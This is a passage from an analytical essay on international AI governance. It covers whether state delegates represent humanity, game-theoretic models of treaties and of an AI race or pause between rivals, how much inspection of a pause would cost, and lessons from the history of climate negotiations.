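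The sceptic has a better case where persuasion failed. It did not win over the United States, which had troops all over the world and in 2002 threatened UN peacekeeping missions until the Security Council gave American personnel a year's immunity from the court. China, India and Indonesia have not joined either, and more than half of the world's people live in countries outside the court. In AI, the governments hardest to persuade may likewise be those with the most to give up.

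Governments that support an agreement can also later disagree about what they agreed to. Many African governments helped to found the International Criminal Court and later accused it of singling out Africans. *Constitutionalization?* (Reinold, 2014), a study of Africa's relations with the court, describes the making of such fundamental rules as a contest between rival lawmakers to control the terms of debate. A government gains an advantage if it gets others to describe its preferred rule as humanity's, whether or not the description is accurate.

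Risse accepted that governments often argue without intending to change their minds, but thought their own arguments could trap them. Until about 1990, King Hassan II of Morocco answered criticism of his human rights record by telling foreigners not to interfere. He then set up a human rights commission, and two years later told the UN that the Universal Declaration of Human Rights reflected values that Morocco had held for fourteen centuries. His critics could now ask why his government was violating its own values, and its record improved. The king was also under pressure at home and abroad, so it is hard to know how much the arguments achieved on their own. Still, when a government says its AI policy serves humanity, other delegations can ask how it does so.

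Arguing also has an advantage for people who are absent. Although they have no votes and nothing to trade, there can still be a good argument about what they stand to lose, which someone in the room has to make.

### Who is missing

A delegate can honestly report her government's position without reporting what her people want. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 74 percent of the world's population, about 6 billion people, lived in autocracies at the end of 2025. The report comes from V-Dem, a project that asks thousands of experts to rate political systems. Of the world's population, 28 percent live in closed autocracies such as China, where citizens cannot choose their leaders in multiparty elections. Another 46 percent live in electoral autocracies, where multiparty elections are not free or fair enough for the country to count as a democracy. Only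 7 percent live in liberal democracies, a category that the United States left in 2025.

Democracy looks much more widespread when measured by countries instead of people, since 87 of 179 countries are democracies. Nord and colleagues emphasize population more because they do not think progress in small countries makes up for decline in large ones.

People in an autocracy can sometimes remove their government. The 74 percent includes India, where voters took away the governing party's parliamentary majority in 2024. If India counted as a democracy, the figure would be about 57 percent. According to Our World in Data, the number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion in 2016 to 2.2 billion in 2025, and India accounts for most of that fall. Another 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that their classification is uncertain.

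A delegate from an autocracy may still serve the people of that country. People in China have as much to lose from an AI disaster as anyone else, and their government has its own reasons to prevent one. But if the government misjudges what they want, they have no safe way to correct it, so it meets at most half of Pitkin's standard for a representative.

Democracies leave people out as well. A group that makes up a fifth of the population in each of five equally populous countries is as large as any one of those countries, yet it may have no delegate. The Kurds, perhaps 30 million people living mainly in Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria, are in roughly this position. So are speakers of a minority language that AI models handle badly, if they live on both sides of a border and neither government cares. Stateless people have even less representation, because no country recognises them as citizens.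 The UN refugee agency counts more than 4 million of them and believes the real number is much higher.

### A vote that protected later players

People born in 2080 depend on somebody alive today caring what happens to them. In *Cooperating with the future*, Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014) tested whether people would leave something for others who could never repay them. Each generation of five players shared a pool of 100 units, and each player could take up to 20. If they took 50 or less in total, the pool refilled for the next generation; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation there was an 80 percent chance of another.

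When players decided individually, 68 percent of them took no more than their fair share of 10 units. But only four of the 18 games that went on to a second generation still had a pool, and none had one by the fourth generation. Three players who take 10 units and two who take 20 together use up 70, so a greedy minority can ruin the pool for everyone who comes later.

In another 20 games, the players voted on how much each person should take, and everyone received the median vote, the one in the middle. Three moderate players could now outvote two greedy ones, and all 20 pools lasted until the end of their games. The players also became more moderate, with 88 percent proposing 10 units or less. Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured people who were willing to hold back but feared that others would not. When the limit was lower than 50 units, the vote worked somewhat less well but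 still far better than no vote.

The vote had to bind everyone to preserve the pool reliably. In another version of the game, it bound only three of the five players, and the other two took what they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate thousands of longer games. After 15 generations, 84 percent of pools survived when the vote bound all five players, but only 1.5 percent survived when it bound three. The researchers compared the weaker version to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. The countries with the most advanced AI companies will resemble the two unbound players if they stay out of an AI treaty.

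The median vote protected later players because most of the current ones wanted to protect them. A selfish majority could have voted to empty the pool. The players also voted as individuals, whereas delegates vote on behalf of countries. In the three-country example, 66 percent of people preferred Y, which is almost the same as the share of players who were moderate in the games without a vote. If Y had protected future generations, the delegates would still have rejected it.

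### The case for states

Despite these faults, states have a good claim to represent humanity. A meeting of all 193 UN member states would include the governments of nearly everyone in the world. Refugees and minorities may have no delegate of their own, but they nearly always live under a government that other delegations can question about them.

States can also carry out what they agree. A government can license AI companies, inspect their data centres and prosecute people who hide accidents. An assembly of ordinary citizens from every country might write a fairer rule on reporting accidents, but it could not fine a company for breaking it.

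None of the alternatives has a better mandate. AI companies know more about their models than any ministry, but they answer to their owners. Campaign groups can speak for refugees or future generations, as they did in Rome for victims of war crimes, but they choose their own causes and the people they speak for cannot dismiss them. An elected world parliament would count everyone once, but if it gave out seats by population, about three-quarters of its members would come from countries that V-Dem classes as autocracies, where the governments would run the elections.

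People may also prefer to take part through their own country. *Minimizing the threat of a positive majority deficit in two-tier voting systems* acknowledges that counting votes by group can defeat a popular majority, but notes that people may identify with their group and feel less alienated if their vote is recorded there. People also know whom to hold responsible when their own country decides for them. For example, Kenyans who dislike a treaty on AI testing can find out which government accepted it for them and try to vote that government out.

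## When do states with separate interests cooperate?

Nobody can force a government to comply with what a conference decides, however fairly the conference combines its members' positions. Each government will compare what its own country would lose and gain by complying, and much of the benefit may go to other countries. Suppose the conference on testing AI models asks every state to withhold models that fail a safety test. If our delegate's country complied, it would lose some revenue, and every country would become slightly safer. Her government does best if the other 99 states comply and it doesn't.

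Free riding means enjoying a benefit without contributing to it. Parties face a collective-action problem when each does best by not contributing, though all would gain if all contributed.

### A treaty with four members

The simplest model has *N* states. Each can restrain itself at a cost *c*, and its restraint gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. No state gains by restraining itself alone, because *b* is less than *c*, but all of them gain if all restrain themselves, because *Nb* is greater than *c*.

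Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 states (*N*), and that each state that restrains itself gives up 3.5 (*c*) and provides a benefit of 1 (*b*) to every state, including itself. If all of them restrain themselves, each receives 100 and gives up 3.5, for a net gain of 96.5 and a world total of 9,650. But any state that drops out saves 3.5 and loses only 1.

Now let some states sign a treaty and decide together whether to restrain. They count the benefits they give each other, so restraint is worthwhile for a group of *n* members once *nb* is at least *c*. Here that takes four members, and a treaty of four holds together for the following reasons:

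- Each member receives 4, pays 3.5 and gains 0.5.
- If one member leaves, the other three stop restraining, because 3 is less than 3.5. The leaver ends up with nothing, so it stays.
- An outsider receives 4 for free. By joining, it would make the benefit 5 but pay 3.5, leaving 1.5, so it stays out.
- In a treaty of five, any member could leave and collect 4 instead of 1.5, because the remaining four would carry on.

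Economists call this a self-enforcing agreement because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. The number of members is *c*/*b*, rounded up to a whole number. The four members produce a world total of 386, about 4 percent of the total under full membership.

No third party can enforce environmental treaties between states. Starting from this fact, *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found, partly through simulations, that such treaties can do little when the gains from cooperation are large. *International Environmental Agreements among Heterogeneous Countries with Social Preferences* (Kolstad, 2014) gives the simple version above and credits it to later work by Barrett and the economist Alistair Ulph.

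Treaties can be much larger, but only when there is less to gain from cooperation. When the loss from restraint rises to 94.5, the self-enforcing treaty has 95 members and yields 522.5 of a possible 550, which is nearly all of a small gain. In *A Theory of International Co-operation*, Barrett (1998) proved this pattern for agreements among about 200 countries. He also concluded that the main obstacle is deterring free riders, and that making members comply is less of a problem. If a delegate secures strict penalties for violations, they may therefore apply only to the few states willing to sign.

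This pessimism depends on what the other states do when one leaves. If the other 99 would all abandon restraint, a state that left a universal treaty would lose 96.5, so none would leave. Tulkens (1997), in *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs*, contrasted the prediction of small coalitions with a rival view that one grand coalition can be stable. Vosooghi, Arvaniti and van der Ploeg, using a different concept of stability from Barrett's, likewise found that much larger climate coalitions could last. In the example, though, the threat to abandon restraint is hard to believe, because the state that left knows the remaining 99 would each gain 95.5 by carrying on.

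### Giving foreigners a weight

So far, every government has ignored the benefits it gives to others. Suppose a delegate values a gain to any foreign state at *w* times the same gain to her own. Barder's ideal diplomat, who disregards nationality, has a *w* of 1. A strictly national delegate has a *w* of 0. Restraint is then worthwhile, even alone, if

*b* + *w*(*N* − 1)*b* ≥ *c*.

With 100 states and a cost of 3.5, this requires a *w* of about 0.025. A delegate could value foreigners' gains at about a fortieth of her compatriots' and still favour restraint, because 99 other countries benefit. With only two states, a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1.5, she would need a *w* of 0.5. Cooperation can therefore require much less regard for outsiders among many states than between two rivals.

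The number of states is only part of the reason. If each of the 100 states gave up 94.5 by restraining itself, the delegate would need to give foreigners' interests a weight of about 0.94, which is close to perfect impartiality. Slight regard for foreigners is enough when a state gives up little compared with the good its restraint does around the world. Self-interested treaties also capture the smallest share of the possible gains in that case.

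However, regard for other states can backfire if it falls short of the threshold. If every government gives each other state's gains a weight of 0.01, two states find joint restraint worthwhile. Each loses 1.5, but together they give each of the 98 outsiders 2, which each of the pair values at almost 2 in total. The other two members of the old treaty can then stop restraining, and the world total falls from 386 to 193. All states restrain only when the weight passes 0.025, and they then need no treaty.

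Kolstad found a similar pattern using preferences that economists had developed from experiments. Concern for others made cooperation rational in more situations but shrank the stable treaty. In *Can altruism stabilise international climate agreements?*, van der Pol, Weikard and van Ierland (2012) modelled governments that considered other countries' interests only when deciding whether to join, and altruism then enlarged the coalition. A country that wants to help humanity may do better to insist on a broad treaty than to announce beforehand how much it will do on its own.

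Some governments seem to give weight to other countries' welfare. *Optimal altruism & public goods* (Hahn and Ritz, 2014) cites climate policies, including the European Union's 2020 package, whose costs exceeded their domestic benefits. The governments may have had other motives, such as helping a new industry or looking responsible. In most talks, the delegate's instructions, rather than her own values, determine how much weight she gives that welfare.

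### When a rival's gain counts as a loss

Realists, who form one of the main schools of international relations, doubt that governments can safely be indifferent to how much other states gain. Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that because no authority protects states from each other, an insecure state offered a profitable deal must ask, "Who will gain more?" It cares about relative gains, or how much it gains compared with its rivals. John Mearsheimer argued in the mid-1990s that international institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power and do little to change how states behave.

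Joseph Grieco stated the idea precisely in 1988, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*. In his formula, a state's satisfaction is its own gain minus *k* times the amount by which its partner's gain exceeds its own. This is equivalent to giving its own gain a weight of 1 and its partner's gain a weight of −*k*/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1, a state counts every dollar its partner earns as a loss of 50 cents. As *k* grows, the partner's weight approaches −1, and the state comes to care only about the difference between the two gains.

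Realists argue that a government may worry about a partner's gains without being spiteful, because the partner may use them to build weapons and nobody can guarantee that it will stay friendly. A government might value the lives of people in a rival country and still fear what the rival's army would do with better AI. So *w* can be positive for medicine and negative for military technology in the same relationship, and a government may tell its delegate to support the other country's gains in one clause and limit them in the next.

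### Cooperation without goodwill

Liberal institutionalists accept the realists' starting point, that states are self-interested and have no world government, but they think self-interest can support much more cooperation than realists expect. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) argued that international institutions help states make deals by giving them information, making negotiation easier and making reputations matter. *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (Axelrod and Keohane, 1985) explains cooperation largely by how much states' interests overlap, how much they care about the future and how many states are involved.

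In the earlier example of two states with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 1.5, each state gains 0.5 if both show restraint. If one cheats, it gains 1 and the other loses 0.5. If neither shows restraint, neither gains anything. In a single round, a state with a *w* of 0 cheats whatever the other does.

If the rounds continue indefinitely, each state can promise to show restraint as long as the other does, and to abandon restraint for good after a violation. A state that cheats then gets 1 in that round and nothing afterwards. If both states keep the promise, each gets 0.5 every round, which is worth 0.5/(1 − *δ*) today, where the discount factor *δ* is the present value of one unit of benefit in the next round. Keeping the promise is worth at least as much as cheating if *δ* is 0.5 or higher, even if the states have no goodwill toward each other.

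Relative gains make this harder. Let each state subtract *r* times its rival's gain, so that *r* equals −*w*. Mutual restraint is now worth only 0.5(1 − *r*) a round, while cheating is worth 1 + 0.5*r*, because the rival's loss of 0.5 has become attractive. Cooperation therefore requires

0.5(1 − *r*)/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1 + 0.5*r*, or *δ* ≥ (0.5 + *r*)/(1 + 0.5*r*).

Cooperation also depends on how quickly states detect violations. If a violation goes unnoticed for a second round, the cheater benefits twice before the punishment begins. The table shows the lowest discount factor that supports cooperation in each case.

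| Weight on the rival's gain | Cheating noticed after one round | Cheating noticed after two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| −0.5 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| −1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Any state that discounts the future has a *δ* below 1, so pure rivals never cooperate in this game. For less hostile states, faster inspection can make up for some hostility. A state with a *δ* of 0.85 and a weight of −0.5 will keep an agreement if inspection reveals cheating after one round, but not if it takes two.

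The two schools therefore disagree partly about the size of *r* and *δ*, which algebra cannot settle. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues this against textbook versions of the debate, saying that liberals cannot use a simple game to dismiss a realist's worry about relative gains. Patience can also hinder diplomacy, because if two governments expect to live under an agreement for decades, each has a reason to hold out for better terms before signing.

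The payoffs from cooperating can change. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation under the security dilemma* that states cooperate more readily when being exploited does them little harm, and when others can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A country can use an AI system that finds software weaknesses to patch its own hospitals' software or to attack another country's. An inspector who sees the system may not know which use the country intends. A delegate could reduce suspicion by proposing that states share the patches.

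### Two rivals among a hundred states

Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), replied that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less when there are more states. Suppose a deal gives each of two countries a gain of 0.5. If they are the only countries and each cares only about its lead over the other, the deal is worthless to both. Now add eight countries outside the deal, and let each country compare itself with the average of the other nine. For either partner, the other nine gain about 0.06 on average, so it moves about 0.44 ahead. A country that refuses all such deals will fall behind those that accept them.

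In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Grieco accused Snidal of choosing assumptions that avoided the realist argument. A state is indeed more likely to fear a particular rival than an average of other states. Pakistan, for example, compares itself with India, regardless of how Portugal does. Snidal's reply also works best for deals whose gains stay with the partners. Restraint that protects everyone requires the partners to give something up without gaining a lead over outsiders.

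Robert Powell, the third participant in that exchange, had modelled concern about relative gains as a consequence of the danger of war. A partner's gains can become a threat when fighting would do little enough harm to be a serious option, but they matter much less when war would be too destructive. A delegate in an AI negotiation would therefore do better to ask what a rival could do with a gain, and how soon, than whether a government is realist or liberal by temperament.

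The hundred-state case fits accident reporting reasonably well, because many countries use AI and few could turn an accident report into a weapon. The United States and China are much closer to the two-state case when the issue is restraining the most advanced models, and there Snidal's own result gives the realists their strongest argument.

### Total effort, the least careful state and the leader

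A global public good benefits every country, including those that did not contribute to it. In Barrett's model, each state's restraint adds the same amount to that benefit. In the 1980s, the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that public goods can also depend on the smallest contribution or on the largest. AI has examples of all three kinds, and how some of its dangers are classified depends on what one believes about the technology.

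Some harms depend on how much all countries together do to prevent them. Each country that secures its computers removes a few of the machines that criminals use to attack others, and each that pays for safety research adds to what everyone knows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the temptation to free-ride on other people's safety investments. Barrett's treaty addresses this problem, and it helps a great deal if states give even a small weight to foreigners' interests.

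Other harms depend on the least careful state. If one country lets a company publish a model that can help design a pathogen, strict rules in 99 others may achieve little. States then have little reason to free ride, since a state that defects destroys the benefit it hoped to enjoy. But each state still needs assurance that all the others will comply. Even if each of 99 foreign governments is 95 percent likely to comply, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them do is about 0.6 percent. A delegate's goodwill cannot change those odds, but her government might do more for humanity by paying for inspectors in a poor country than by tightening its own rules further.

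Some harms depend on one leading country. Suppose the first country to build superintelligent AI, meaning a system that greatly exceeds people at nearly all economically relevant work, can stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. The world's safety then depends mainly on how careful that country is, and people elsewhere need its government to give their interests some weight. In the earlier example, if extra care costs the leader 3.5 and benefits each of 100 countries by 1, the leader will take that care if it gives benefits to other countries a weight of about 0.025, for a net world gain of 96.5. If it gives them no weight, the other 99 countries could more than cover its loss by paying it 0.03 each, though each would prefer the others to pay.

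*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause frontier AI development while continuing safety research. In the model, the benefit of a pause depends on whether the first country to reach the most advanced stage can end the danger from the other. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent if the first country can end that danger, but only to 79 percent if both countries' programmes stay dangerous until each is finished. The inputs come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and are not estimates of the real risk. But the comparison explains why two delegates who want the same pause may disagree about whether it is worth anything.

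### Is the AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who oppose a pause often say that the United States must race because China will, and that China must race because the United States will. They are describing a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is the betrayal, and whether they are right depends on the stakes.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, modelled two countries trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do most of the work that people do with their minds. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to succeed receives *A* and the other receives *B*. A country that keeps to the baseline against an accelerating rival wins with probability *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost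 *c* from the added danger, so this is a case of the least careful state. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, accelerating against a careful rival adds 2 to a country's expected prize. Both countries therefore race if the danger reduces each one's expected payoff by less than 2. If it reduces the payoff by more than 2, each prefers to stay careful as long as the other does. This is a coordination problem, which better information can solve.

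The same formula can include the weight *w* that a country gives to foreign gains. One country's advantage from accelerating is the other's loss, while both suffer the danger, so the weight multiplies the threshold by (1 − *w*)/(1 + *w*). With a *w* of 0.5, the two countries stop having a prisoner's dilemma once the harm from the danger reaches 0.67 instead of 2. With a *w* of −0.5, the harm has to reach 6. But if *A* and *B* already include the fear of a rival's power, a negative weight counts that fear twice.

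Mutual acceleration remains stable in this model however large the danger is. If a country's rival has accelerated, the country will suffer *c* anyway, so it gains nothing by being careful. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that a racing equilibrium persists among competing AI firms in its model, even when safety progress is almost as fast as AI development could be.

Repetition helps less than it does in the liberal institutionalists' game, because the arrival of AGI ends the contest. Abraham and colleagues give each round a probability *p* that nobody succeeds. If countries cannot punish each other, baseline development is stable only if it earns sufficiently more than acceleration before AGI arrives. Suppose the prize from accelerating exceeds the danger by 1 unit. Baseline development then has to earn about 0.11 units more per round if *p* is 0.9, and 1 unit more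 if *p* is 0.5. So promises of future cooperation are much less persuasive if governments think AGI is close.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put the danger in the hands of the leader instead. In their model of a moratorium on superintelligence, a country that pauses is perfectly safe if it still wins, while one that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control. They measure the cost of losing control against the value of a safe victory. If two evenly matched countries expect the winner to take everything, and are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the model's formulas give these thresholds:

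- If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, both countries race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

If winning brings a smaller advantage, 0.7 on Roussel and colleagues' scale instead of 1, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. When one country is well ahead and losing control is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the rival races because it sees a chance to overtake. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". In that case, a delegate from the leading country who praises its restraint may be encouraging the rival to race.

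*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a simpler threshold for cooperation. It assumes that nothing happens if neither country builds superintelligence, and that if one country builds it alone, either that country wins or everyone is doomed. If its rival pauses, a country does better to pause too when the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, any risk above 10 percent is enough. Katzke and Futerman (2024) had likewise called the race a trust dilemma. They argued that if superintelligence offers a decisive military advantage, a race to build it would be dangerous enough to make cooperation the sounder strategy.

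In both accounts, self-interest is enough to make a pause attractive. A delegate with no regard for foreigners could still serve them well by convincing a rival that her country will keep its word. But the thresholds depend on what governments believe, and governments disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern has been rising, and cite the order President Biden signed in 2023 requiring companies to share safety results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that President Trump later rescinded it. A foreign delegate deciding whether to trust an American promise would have to consider both the order and its reversal.

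More competitors would probably make a moratorium harder, as Roussel and colleagues expect from earlier work. This is consistent with the arithmetic about many states, in which a small regard for others has more effect when more countries benefit from restraint. Competitors are the countries that can build the dangerous system, and each additional one gives everyone another rival to worry about.

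### What inspectors can buy

A government that wants a mutual pause still needs to know whether the other side is pausing. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing agreements by how much a defector could raise its chance of winning the race under each one. A smaller increase narrows the gap between 0.5 and *x* in the RAND formula, so less danger is enough to deter a state from accelerating. Early detection helps because it leaves a cheater little time to build a lead.

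Detection will be imperfect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states will spend heavily to evade inspection, and recommends combining several methods, none of them sufficient on its own. Gan's model suggests that weak inspection might still deter cheating, at least for a while.

In that model, the leading country begins six months ahead. Both countries freeze their AI capabilities, but their computing power keeps growing. If the follower secretly resumes development, it learns partly from the leader's existing work and partly from its own research. It would need 12 months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, and less time later because it would have more computing power. The visible gap between the two countries stays the same throughout the pause.

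When the catch-up time is shorter, the leader has less time to discover cheating and respond, so the agreement needs more monitoring. The countries will accept the burden of this extra monitoring only while the pause remains worth more to them than an open race, whose value Gan sets at 1.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Value of the pause to each country, after monitoring costs |
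|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. The payoffs are invented, so these figures don't predict how long a real treaty would last, but they show how strongly the cost of monitoring affects what diplomats can achieve.

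Deterrence in this example requires only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheater in time, because a cheater would lose enough if caught to make the gamble unattractive. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, so countries that fear a reckless rival would want far more inspection than deterrence requires. Gan's monitoring cost covers resources but not the danger that inspectors may learn military secrets, which other scholars think is a main reason arms control is rare.

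Evenly matched rivals find it harder to cooperate. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it catches up in 4.4 months, and no agreement can start unless monitoring becomes cheaper. If the two countries are also equal in capability, the outcome depends on how large a lead has to be before it is decisive. An agreement can last 12.4 months if a cheater needs the equivalent of 12 months' progress at full speed to gain a decisive lead, but it cannot begin if six months' progress is enough. This fits the realist view that the sooner a relative gain turns into power over others, the less two rivals can safely agree.

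The two countries can also promise to match each other's safety research. In the example, this makes the pause more valuable and extends it from 18.9 to 25.5 months. A delegate could propose this promise without asking either side to give up its lead.

All of this assumes that a country will resume development if it catches the other cheating. Gan's governments believe that a mutual race carries a 40 percent chance of catastrophe. If they believed the scenario's figure of 80 percent, the leader would rather keep waiting than join such a race, and the follower would know this. Six months of safety research would make the threat credible, but the agreement would then last only until month 10.4. A government that also cared about deaths abroad would be even less willing to carry out the threat. Its delegate would need a penalty she would be willing to impose, such as cutting off the cheater's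 chip supply.

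## What have climate talks shown?

Climate talks are the longest test of whether state delegates can negotiate something that benefits everyone. Governments began negotiating a climate treaty in 1991 and have been bargaining ever since over a common good that is expensive to protect. Nearly every state takes part, there is no strong penalty for leaving, and the science is much firmer than it is for AI.

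### From Rio to Paris

In 1988 Malta tried to repeat its success with the seabed by asking the UN General Assembly to declare the climate part of the common heritage of mankind. The Assembly preferred "common concern", which implied no shared ownership. The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (1992) kept that phrase and set the goal of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. But George H. W. Bush's administration refused binding targets, so rich countries promised only to aim to return their emissions to earlier levels. Delegates could endorse a goal for all humankind without committing their governments to much, and every government eventually joined.

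The convention left its members to agree on a voting rule at the first annual Conference of the Parties, or COP, held in Berlin in 1995. One draft would have let a two-thirds majority decide when consensus failed. Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected, and without a voting rule the other members could not outvote them. Every COP since has applied the draft rules of procedure without the rule on voting, so decisions need consensus.

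Whether a text counts as consensus depends partly on who chairs the talks. In Cancún in 2010, the Mexican foreign minister, Patricia Espinosa, declared a text adopted over Bolivia's objection, saying that one country did not have a veto. In Doha two years later, the Qatari chair adopted a text over Russia's objection. Russia retaliated in 2013 by holding up one of the negotiating bodies for a whole session and demanding a discussion of how the parties make decisions. The parties were still discussing this at COP31 in November 2026, where they failed to agree and carried the issue over to the next conference (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). Majority voting would allow bolder texts, though an outvoted state could still refuse to carry them out.

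The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for rich countries but not for developing ones. Five months before the conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any such arrangement. Vice-President Al Gore flew to Kyoto and told the American delegation to be more flexible, which then accepted a cut of 7 percent from 1990 levels. In Putnam's terms, the deal lay far outside the American win-set. President Clinton never sent the protocol to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. Canada left in 2011 with its emissions well above its target and faced no penalty. The countries that stayed met their targets as a group, but largely because industry in Russia and eastern Europe had collapsed after 1990.

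The Copenhagen conference of 2009 suggests that instructions from home are not the main obstacle. More than a hundred heads of state and government came in person, with the power to change their delegates' instructions, but they used that freedom much as their ministries would have wished. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the core of the text among themselves on the last day. It mentioned a 2°C limit on warming and promised poor countries $100 billion a year by 2020, but let each country choose its own emissions target. According to Mark Lynas, who was advising the Maldives, China's negotiator even insisted on removing a long-term target that applied only to rich countries. When the text reached the full conference overnight, Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money on offer to thirty pieces of silver. Bolivia, Venezuela and a few others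 also objected, and the conference only "took note" of the deal instead of adopting it.

Under the treaty that governments agreed in Paris in 2015, each state writes its own pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and must submit a new one every five years. States must report regularly on their pledges but are not required to achieve them. Delegates therefore arrive with a position that their country has already settled through domestic debate.

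The final draft of the Paris Agreement said that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. American lawyers thought that word would oblige President Obama to ask the Senate for approval, which he would not have got, so the American delegation pressed for "should" instead. An official read out the change in a list of technical corrections, and the conference adopted the agreement minutes later.

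Because governments set their own pledges, they can set easy ones or submit them late. Only 60 of the 193 parties had submitted or announced 2035 targets by the September 2025 deadline, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on Track for 2.8C Warming as Paris Agreement Overshoot Now Inevitable*. The climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) notes that countries on course to meet their pledges have typically promised less than current trends would deliver.

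### How a conference writes a sentence

A COP is supposed to last two weeks. Delegates must first agree on an agenda, which can be contentious. Before COP30 in Belém, Brazil, governments and groups proposed at least eight extra items for an already crowded agenda, according to IISD's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025). Negotiators then split into parallel meetings and work through draft texts, putting square brackets around any words that anyone opposes. Ministers arrive in the second week to resolve the remaining brackets. The host country, which holds the presidency, consults the main groups and issues compromise texts, often in the middle of the night.

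A country with four delegates can't follow a dozen meetings at once, so it relies on a bloc. Most countries belong to several. Solomon Islands, for example, belongs to the blocs for small island states and least developed countries, and also to the much larger G77 and China, alongside Saudi Arabia and India. National positions are therefore combined twice, first in the blocs and then in the conference. The members of a bloc as varied as the G77 find it easiest to agree about money. IISD's *Daily report for 11 November 2025* (2025) records that the G77 opened in Belém by calling the existing finance goal of $300 billion insufficient. The European Union's 27 members agree on a mandate beforehand, which gives the bloc influence but makes it slow to change its position.

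The dispute over fossil fuels shows how this process shapes agreements. Burning coal, oil and gas causes most of the warming, yet the Paris Agreement never mentions them. At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, the British presidency tried to include a request about coal in the final text.

| Version | Request to governments |
|---|---|
| Draft, 10 November | Speed up the phasing-out of coal |
| Draft, 12 November | Speed up the phase-out of "unabated" coal power |
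| Draft, 13 November | Speed up *efforts towards* the phase-out of unabated coal power |
| Adopted, 13 November | Speed up efforts towards the *phasedown* of unabated coal power |

The word "unabated" exempts power stations that capture their carbon dioxide, and a country can make efforts towards a phase-out without completing one. In the closing session, India's environment minister, Bhupender Yadav, read out the last change, from "phase-out" to "phase down", with China's support. The United States and China had used "phase down" in a joint declaration three days earlier. Yadav fairly complained that the text singled out coal, on which India depends, and not the oil and gas that richer countries burn. The Marshall Islands' envoy accepted the change with great reluctance because her people needed other parts of the deal.

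COP28 in Dubai extended the request to all fossil fuels. The presidency's draft listed steps that countries "could" take, including producing and using less of these fuels. Small islands and the EU rejected it as too weak, while the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, had urged its members to reject any text that targeted fossil fuels. The final version called on countries to contribute to "transitioning away from fossil fuels in energy systems", but it doesn't oblige any particular country to act. No delegation had arrived with that wording as its position. The conference had taken 28 years to name the main cause of climate change.

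### Belém and Antalya

At COP30 in November 2025, more than eighty countries wanted a roadmap for carrying out the Dubai promise. Oil producers and several large developing countries refused, and the final decision did not mention fossil fuels. Brazil offered to write a voluntary roadmap outside the formal talks. Governments did agree to call for tripling finance for adaptation (protection against the effects of warming) by 2035, and to set up a mechanism to help workers and communities through the change to cleaner energy.

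The same dispute blocked the main political text of COP31 in Antalya. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that countries failed to agree on the proposed "pact". Turkey hosted the conference, which ended two days late on 22 November 2026, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, ran the negotiations.

Chatterjee and Kung give the fullest account of the last nights. They write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, and rely on unnamed sources, so their judgement that European brinkmanship wrecked the pact warrants some caution. In their account, delegates saw no new drafts from Thursday until the early hours of Sunday, and several developing-country groups complained that nobody had consulted them. The EU threatened to walk out unless the pact mentioned the transition away from fossil fuels. Along with some small islands and least developed countries,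 it met the presidency and claimed that 130 countries supported a reference to the roadmap. Other negotiators, including some from the same two blocs, told the presidency that a formal decision should contain only what everyone had accepted. One complained that Europeans were asking for an end to fossil fuels while buying gas from Africa.

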